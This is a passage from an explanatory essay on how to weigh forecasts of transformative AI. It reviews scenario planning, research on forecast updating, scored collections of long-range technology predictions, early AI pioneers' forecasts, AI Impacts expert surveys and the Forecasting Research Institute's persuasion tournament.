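A reader who has seen only one scenario can't check whether their probabilities add up to more than 100%. To make that check possible, they can divide the future into periods, such as the next five years, the ten after that, and later or never. They can then imagine how transformative AI might arrive in each of the first two periods, and how it might take longer or never come, writing down a probability for each period right after imagining it. If the probabilities add up to 140%, they know that imagining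 the scenarios is inflating their estimates.

### What scenarios are good for

Scenarios can still be useful. They can reveal possibilities that people had ignored, in which case a higher probability may be correct. In the best-known example, Pierre Wack and other planners at Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios in the early 1970s in which oil-exporting countries restricted supply and prices rose steeply. Most of the industry assumed that cheap oil would continue. When the 1973 oil crisis came, Shell's managers had already thought about how to respond. However, this is one company's success story, and nobody can say how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

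A newly discovered route to early transformative AI should also raise a reader's estimate by no more than the chance they give that route. If a reader at 20% gives a 5% chance to a route they had never considered, they should end at 25% at most. The quality of the writing should not affect the 5% or the 25% limit, and the reader should move less if the route overlaps with ones they had already counted.

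Detailed scenarios can reveal gaps in a forecast too. Someone who claims that AI will automate research and transform the economy by 2031, and then has to describe 2029 month by month, must say where the electricity comes from, who checks the AI's results and why no government intervenes. If the writer can't find a believable answer, that is a good reason to lower the probability of the claim. Critics can often find such gaps more easily in a detailed scenario than in an abstract argument.

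Businesses use a similar technique, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem. Before a project begins, the team imagines that the project has failed and writes down why. This may well make failure seem too likely, but the purpose is to find problems that the team can still fix. Scenarios about AI can similarly help someone plan for transformative AI arriving early, even if that person gives it only a 10% chance.

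To get these benefits without the inflation, readers can write down their probability before reading the scenario. Afterwards, they should list the routes and gaps that were new to them and adjust the probability only for those. If nothing was new but they still feel inclined to raise it, that is probably just because the ending has become easier to picture.

### Do small steps make forecasts better?

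People overreact to weak evidence and to vivid stories, which might suggest that they should always update in small steps. The best evidence for small updates comes from a four-year forecasting tournament with over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) measured how often people updated, how far they moved, and how often they confirmed their previous forecast. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the less skilled tended to make large, infrequent changes or keep their initial forecast.

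This doesn't prove that the small steps caused the accuracy. Someone who starts close to the right answer has no reason to make a large change, and Atanasov and colleagues found that small steps were a sign of early accuracy. The frequent updaters also knew more about the subjects, looked up more information and were more open-minded. People who check the news every day come across many minor facts, which justify only small updates. Their knowledge and effort could explain both the small steps and the good forecasts.

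In an experiment during the tournament, the researchers gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, one hour of training in prediction, they explain in Scientific American. The trained group updated more often and in smaller steps than the untrained group, and was more accurate. The training therefore seems to have caused both changes, although it did not explicitly tell people to update this way. But it could have improved accuracy in another way, such as through better use of base rates, with the smaller steps as a side effect. To find out whether smaller steps themselves improve accuracy, researchers would have to tell some forecasters to make smaller updates and change nothing else.

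A rule of updating in small steps may not always help. If a reader has concluded that 44% is right but moves from 20% to 25% and plans to add a few points every week, their forecast will be wrong for a month for no reason. The card experiment suggests that people already underreact to strong evidence, and the rule would make that worse.

A small update is still a sensible starting point for most essays, because most are weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Readers who stay at 20% for two years and then jump to 80% in an evening have some reason to be suspicious, since updating rarely and making large updates were both more common among the weaker forecasters in the tournament.

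## The record of long-range technology forecasts

In the tournament that linked small updates with accuracy, most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so they are little help in judging an essay about the next five or 30 years. A better guide would be how often confident forecasts of technology ten or more years ahead have come true. The higher that share, the more weight a reader could give to a confident essay.

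In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate long-range forecasts have been. He found a few large collections of old forecasts that had been scored, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

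Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. In 1967, a forecaster predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. When researchers tried to check this, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most old forecasts also come with no probability, or only a word like "possibly" or "likely", which people use for very different chances. This makes it hard to assess the forecaster's judgement. If half of a person's predictions came true, she judged well if she gave each a 50% chance and poorly if she gave each 90%.

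A hit rate also means little unless we know how difficult the forecasts were. Anyone can get a perfect score by predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight-line extrapolation, but such baselines are seldom available. A hit rate alone doesn't give a likelihood ratio. Suppose half of a futurist's predictions come true. If well-informed people would have given a typical prediction a 10% chance beforehand, the futurist's making it had a likelihood ratio of 9. If they would have given it a 50% chance, the ratio was 1, which means the forecast was no reason to update.

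Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the people who produced and funded the most prominent long-range studies had no such plan. It is hard to say why one forecasting method beats another, because very few studies assigned methods at random. Past forecasters may also have faced different questions from today's. Muehlhauser's colleagues had the advantage of knowing the research on good forecasting, and many had practised giving calibrated probabilities, but they wrote their forecasts quickly and rarely had a clear base rate to start from.

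### What the scored collections found

The most famous collection of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

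Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their list of 100 innovations. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even bets, give or take a factor of five. Those bets correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably thought each of the main 100 more than 83% likely. Muehlhauser leans towards this reading, though he finds it hard to imagine that they expected so many radical changes. If he is right, they were hugely overconfident.

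A larger collection of forecasts began as research for the US Department of Defense. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group reported on it in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods they compared did better than a theoretical random guess, though Muehlhauser doesn't find that baseline convincing. Extrapolations of numerical trends were more accurate than opinions, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But the recorded features of the forecasts were not enough to build a model that predicted which ones would succeed.

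Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, drew on the same research, so the two are not independent evidence. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), Fye's team counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon, on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by three years and a 20-year forecast by six. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule allowed them larger errors.

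Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, assessed 81 forecasts of the state of military technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published in the 1990s and 2000, including an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts and could give partial credit. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as "quite high" and think such forecasts are good enough to guide decisions about long-term research.

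| Collection | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, scored by Albright | 100 | 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins, as described by New Space Economy | 1,055 | Short to long | Event happened near the predicted time | Six of eight methods beat a random guess |
| Fye | Same research as Mullins | Up to 10; 11 or more | Event happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39%; 14% |
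| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | Working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | "Quite high" |

The scoring rules alone could produce large differences in measured accuracy. Suppose somebody predicted in 1995 that armies would have robot scouts in 2020, and one country successfully tested such a robot in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true, but Fye's team would count it as a failure because the test came 12 years early and their rule allows only seven and a half. Another study that Kott and Perconti describe scored forecasts of when a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, so a single successful test would not affect the score.

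Kott and Perconti also threw out vague forecasts before scoring, and they reworded statements such as "technology X could be available if research goes well" to say that it would be available. Removing the vague forecasts may well have raised the hit rate, and the rewording probably lowered it.

The accuracy of forecasts also varies by subject. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Fye's team also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they couldn't tell why from their data. New Space Economy suggests that forecasters have better series of measurements to extrapolate in computing. This is mildly encouraging for arguments about AI, but forecasting transformative AI also requires forecasting what happens in laboratories, factories and power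 stations.

Only one of the long-range studies has an obvious baseline, and that study is tiny. In 1981, researchers wrote 18 scenarios about mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the researchers probably had some forecasting skill, but it's hard to say how much.

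### The dispute over the science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Sceptics often replied that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. In 2022 Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small company, to score the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made in their nonfiction. He chose them as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation they owed to their stories, so he hadn't selected them for the accuracy of their predictions.

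Arb searched 475 files, which covered about a third of the three men's nonfiction. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous and near misses | Hit rate if all of those count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
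| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, uses the higher rates. Asimov, who impressed him most, predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. Asimov also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Heinlein made many outlandish claims about space travel, and some of his correct predictions were safe ones, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky says he has no clear benchmark for a good score, but he thinks that if writers guessing casually did this well, people should take careful work on AI seriously.

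The blogger Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Patrick Dixon did best among those with enough precise predictions, at 10%. Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy. An article repeating that claim cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions, but Luu found that only four of the 59 he could score were right.

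Much of the gap comes from the choice of forecasters. Luu agrees that the science fiction writers did significantly better than his futurists, even when he treats near misses as misses. That stricter rule could lower the writers' scores by at most three to nine points, as the table shows, so it can't explain a gap of 20 to 40 points. Neither group is a random sample of people who make serious arguments about technology. Luu thinks most of his futurists understood their subjects only well enough to talk about them at a cocktail party.

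Arb and Luu also treat vague predictions differently. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Luu found that Arb had marked one passage "unambiguously right" although it said only that computers "may well" help people to be creative. Another passage consisted largely of questions about how computers might affect sport. Luu would have left both out, because nothing that happened could have proved them wrong. Since it's easier to count a vague prediction as right than as wrong, excluding such predictions would probably lower the writers' scores.

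Karnofsky's best evidence is how the writers did on difficult predictions. Arb's scorers rated each prediction from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for one with no trend to go on. Among predictions rated 4 or 5 that clearly came out right or wrong, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Getting half right is a much better result when the predictions are surprising than when they are obvious. However, the scorers were guessing decades later what had once seemed surprising. The numbers also become very small under stricter criteria. Only six of Asimov's predictions were difficult, dated, about technology and clearly right or wrong, and he got five of those right. Luu points out that Kurzweil's few successes tended to be dull ones, such as the wider use of cochlear implants, so he deserves no extra credit for making bold predictions that failed.

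Karnofsky and Luu even disagree about how to read the same ratings. In an earlier study by Stuart Armstrong, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky reports that 52% were flatly false. Luu objects that Armstrong's percentages come from adding up all the votes, even though the volunteers chose which predictions to rate. He averages the votes for each prediction instead and finds that only three averages round to "true". Luu is right about the votes, but averaging pushes disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale. By his count, 32 averages round to "false" and 70 fall in between, so his result doesn't show that all but three of the predictions were false.

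Karnofsky adds that people forecasting AI today work much harder than the science fiction writers did and state their uncertainty as probabilities. Luu replies that probabilities don't help if the understanding behind them is poor. He notes that the probability of transformative AI in the model from Cotra's 2020 report ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and says the report's estimate of that price drop had no basis.

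Luu's strictness about dates and wording is better suited to a reader who wants to know whether transformative AI will arrive within five years, because arrival in year eight would be a miss. Karnofsky's more forgiving approach is better for judging whether someone has noticed something real about where a technology is going. An essay can contain that kind of insight and still deserve little influence on the reader's five-year estimate.

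Automated scoring might eventually settle some of this. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1 model find and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. It found 15 predictions, and Arb had found 14. Ten matched, and o1 gave seven of those the same score as Arb. This very small test suggests that scorers can disagree even about what counts as a prediction. GPT-4o, which Spicer tried first, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the text on different runs.

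### Timing, adoption and cost

The collections agree more closely about which kinds of forecast go wrong. Fye's team found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. An AI researcher's certainty that a new method will eventually work is probably better evidence than her estimate of when it will.

It is less clear whether forecasters tend to be too early or too late. Fye's team found that forecasters overestimated the time required as often as they underestimated it. But Cuth (2026), in *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly*, collects confident, dated predictions made since 1940 and concludes that people consistently underestimate how long a difficult technology takes to reach wide use. A Scientific American review of Asimov's 1964 predictions likewise concludes that almost every new technology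 takes longer than people expect. People are more likely to remember a confident promise if it fails, so a collection of well-known predictions will tend to make forecasters look too optimistic. Fye's sample is a better guide to the average forecast, but it may be a worse guide to an essay that stands out because its date is so early.

Forecasters often go wrong about adoption even when they are right about the technology. Asimov expected colonies on the Moon by 2014, and Scientific American blames their absence on a lack of will rather than technology. Dixon foresaw that phone lines would become cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. New Space Economy recommends separating claims about feasibility, working prototypes, use, sales, and large economic effects. Kott and Perconti deliberately considered only whether a working system existed, because whether an army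 fields a weapon depends on politics and war, and this may be one reason their forecasters did so well. Transformative AI requires a large economic effect, so it is harder to forecast that AI systems will transform the world than that they will soon be able to do research.

Costs are another common source of error. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories that would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century, but cheap fusion power never arrived. American energy forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often overlooked how people would respond to prices, including the improvements in efficiency that followed the oil embargoes of the 1970s.

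Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, yet Kurzweil relied on trends and did badly, perhaps because of how he used them. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual increase at the time at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and describes that growth as roughly steady or slowing. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. Extending a measured trend for a few years is much safer than assuming that it will accelerate because other things have.

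Luu found better forecasts among people who knew their field in detail. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, mostly over five to ten years, and Microsoft's leaders described the future of the internet remarkably well in memos from the 1990s. But Luu picked these people because he remembered them being right, so they don't show how often experts succeed. Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft with equally good information, saw no chance of the iPhone gaining significant market share.

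Pessimists have no better record than optimists. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he later extended this to the 1980s. Readers should discount a gloomy or sceptical essay about AI as much as a hopeful one.

Studies of political forecasting have been better designed than studies of technology forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts precise questions with fixed answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. People often quote his finding that accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, but Muehlhauser found that the drop was smaller than he had assumed. Few forecasts longer than five years had come due when Tetlock wrote the book, and he and his colleagues published more evidence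 on long-range forecasts in 2023. Many of the long-range questions are about things that change slowly, such as borders or which countries have nuclear weapons. Forecasters can do quite well on these by predicting no change, but transformative AI would be an enormous change.

### How far to discount a confident essay

Kahn and Wiener's list gives a rough estimate of how much to discount confident arguments. Suppose they gave each innovation a 92.5% chance, the middle of their range, and that an innovation had a 20% chance of arriving even if their reasoning about it was unsound. The soundness formula then matches their 45% hit rate if about 34% of their arguments were sound. Changing the 20% to 10% raises that share to 42%, and changing it to 30% lowers it to 24%. If the essay that implies 80% has a 24% to 42% chance of being sound, it would take the reader from 20% to somewhere between 34%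 and 45%.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other sets of forecasts. The 80% hit rate for computers and communications implies that 83% of the arguments were sound, in which case the essay should move the reader's probability to 70%. Kurzweil's 7% hit rate is below the 20% assumed for unsound arguments, so it would give the reader no reason to move at all. No collection provides a single base rate for arguments about AI, and nobody should choose a collection because its answer is convenient.

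In Fye's study, shorter-range forecasts succeeded 38–39% of the time, compared with 14% for longer-range ones. An essay about the next five years is more like the shorter-range forecasts. An essay that names a particular year three decades away belongs with the less successful group, even though the later date looks more cautious.

Still, in most of these collections, fewer than half of the forecasts came true, and many that failed were ones the forecasters had considered very likely. A reader should therefore have a specific reason to give an essay more than a 50% chance of being sound. Giving it a 50% chance would move the reader who started at 20% to 50%. If that reader chose 40% because ambitious arguments often fail, they have already allowed for this record.

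## The record of forecasts about AI

In those collections, forecasts about computers did better than most, but early forecasts of human-level AI did badly. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, another of the field's founders, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

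Sceptics about short timelines often cite failures like this one, while people who expect transformative AI soon point to tasks that AI did almost immediately, though forecasters had thought they were years away.

### The pioneers and their reasons

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length Simon's reasons for his predictions. Computers had so far mostly solved problems that people could state in numbers and work out by a known procedure, but most decisions in an organisation are vaguer. Researchers were beginning to understand the rules of thumb, or heuristics, that people use on vaguer problems, and to program computers to use them. Simon, Newell and a colleague had built a program that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. Other programs played draughts, designed small electric motors or composed music. Simon warned that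 successful examples were "still very few", but thought research was moving fast enough to justify his predictions.

The weak step in Simon's argument was from small problems to large ones. His theory that computers could use heuristics was adequate, but he had no model of how quickly difficulty would grow with the size of the problem. A program that tries out promising moves can do well with hundreds of possibilities and still fail hopelessly with billions. By 1982 a writer in *Fortune* was warning of the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a program solve an easy problem and conclude that a useful thinking machine will follow.

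Simon never accepted that his predictions had failed. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange with the computer scientist Rapaport, he calls them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and says he would make them again in the same position. He has a point about whether a computer could become the best chess player in the world, but his predictions would have misled anyone who planned for it to happen by 1967.

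Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable within 20 years of "any work that a man can do". People usually cite it from Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, but it dates from a 1960 essay. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, isn't sure that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning those where machines outdid them least. He named work on rough ground, service jobs that involve meeting people, and some kinds of unstructured problem solving. The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's economic predictions hold up remarkably well. They depended on what machines would be relatively good at, so they could be right even though Simon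 was wrong about how soon machines would be able to do everything.

I. J. Good also expected machines to take over research soon. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier guess.

Some of the most notorious forecasts are less reliably documented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got much else wrong, including Alan Turing's first name. Muehlhauser also found that excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. A search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three made between 1971 and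 1992. So the common complaint that experts have repeatedly promised human-level AI rests largely on one period, from 1956 to about 1973, and on a few famous people.

Their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Even so, most expected such computers before 2022, and very few people would say they existed by then.

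Muehlhauser, who admits he has the benefit of hindsight, tried to work out whether he would have believed the optimists. He guesses he might well have if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks his view would have been closer to that of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer. Muehlhauser was also impressed by a 1965 critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He considers it largely correct about the methods of the time, but AI researchers hardly responded to it.

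### Always 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Their database held 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Of the experts' predictions, 34% lay 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the non-experts'. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts added no value and that everyone should be far less certain about AI timelines. They found no support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

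The comparison with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't say who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and had taken "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. As a result, Good, Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

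| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, but they look different. The dates in the first row may be early partly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

The similarity to past failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only predictions with fairly short horizons could have failed by 2012, so the failed ones were bound to cluster there. A prediction made in 1990 for the year 2060, for example, could not have failed yet.

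AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the same data to produce its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which contains 65 predictions. Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future. The six made before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All of them fell below the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the bias in published statements at less than ten years. The typical researcher therefore probably expects AI somewhat later than essays and interviews suggest.

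Repeating "20 years" can be rational. If an event has a constant 3.4% chance of happening each year, the median remaining wait is always 20 years, however long people have already waited. But a long wait is still evidence against that rate, because someone who assumed it in 1960 would have given only a 10% chance of reaching 2026 without the event.

### Forecasts that were too late

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers couldn't translate between languages because translation takes intuition, which they lack. Computers now translate routinely. Shannon, though cautious about the near future, wrote in 1963 that predictions about technology are usually far too conservative because people extend a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

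In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked AI researchers when machines would be able to perform various tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared their answers with what happened. The researchers expected that by 2026 AI would write simple sorting programs in Python and give good answers to questions with no definite right answer. Alexander judges that it did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. But the same researchers expected a program to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. Neither had happened when he made the comparison. So the researchers erred in both directions, though they clearly underestimated language models.

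According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Shortly before that, forecasters may instead have expected too much progress. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a 2021 analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak, inconclusive signs of this.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey several times, so these surveys are the best record of how researchers' timelines have changed. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. This definition is stricter than that of transformative AI because it covers every task, including physical ones, but looser because such machines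 need only be feasible, not in use.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used nearly identical questions. The latest survey appeared in September 2026.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Years from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | 2042 | 16 |

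The forecast date hardly moved in the first six years. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by 2026.

The wording of the question matters much more than any of these changes. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2,778 respondents gave this a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later than their corresponding date for high-level machine intelligence. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

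One explanation is that the occupation question began with particular jobs, including one that respondents thought would be among the last to be automated. This probably made them think of obstacles, much as describing an event's possible causes makes the event seem more likely. Respondents who gave the chance of high-level machine intelligence within a fixed number of years also tended to put it later than those who gave the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%.

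Someone who quotes 2047 and someone who quotes 2116 can therefore be citing the same researchers in the same month. AI Impacts kept the wording fixed across its surveys, so the trend is more informative than any of the dates. Other surveys worded their questions differently, which makes them hard to compare with this series. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys of AI timelines since 1972, and its own survey, from 2019, reworded so many of the AI Impacts questions that much of the data isn't comparable. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Those dates are similar to the 2026 result, but their question covered only machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. If researchers now give a similar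 date for something harder, their views have moved further than the two dates suggest.

### A tournament that paid people to persuade one another

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out what happens when people have to defend their forecasts, which surveys don't ask them to do. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people selected for their unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts, most of them in AI, biology, nuclear war or climate change. From June to October they forecast dozens of risks and technical developments, some two years ahead and some as late as 2100.

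The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. Those teams then merged into mixed teams. In the last stage, participants read another mixed team's case and updated their forecasts once more. The institute paid for accuracy and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so everyone had a financial reason to find the other side's best arguments and to present their own well.

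*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 as 20%, and of human extinction as 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Months of discussion changed few people's minds and brought the two groups little closer together. To move from 1% to 6% on extinction, a superforecaster would have had to give the experts' case a likelihood ratio of about 6, and few can have thought it was nearly that strong.

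The institute later tried again with people who disagreed even more. On average, one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. Together, the groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

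A reader who moves from 20% to 80% after a single essay is updating far more than these people did. The reader may still be right, since the participants may have been stubborn, or may already have known most of the arguments and so had little left to update on. Both groups could have been right to stay where they were only if they had good reasons that they couldn't explain to each other. Still, a newcomer who finds an argument overwhelming should ask why it failed to move people whom the institute paid to consider it.

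### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and four of those were about AI. Three concerned scores on benchmarks, or standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

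| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. Language models got better at reasoning and mathematics faster than people had foreseen, which probably explains most of each of the four results. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. They are far from independent, so the true factor may be closer to 4 than to 65.

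Forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the median superforecaster expected machines to capture about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

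Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so it's a poor rule for estimating when a very unusual event will occur. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

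The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May of that year. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert puts it at 2050, and the median superforecaster at 2047. A forecaster who gave both of the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, half of the 80%, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century.

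In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Two ways to read the surprises

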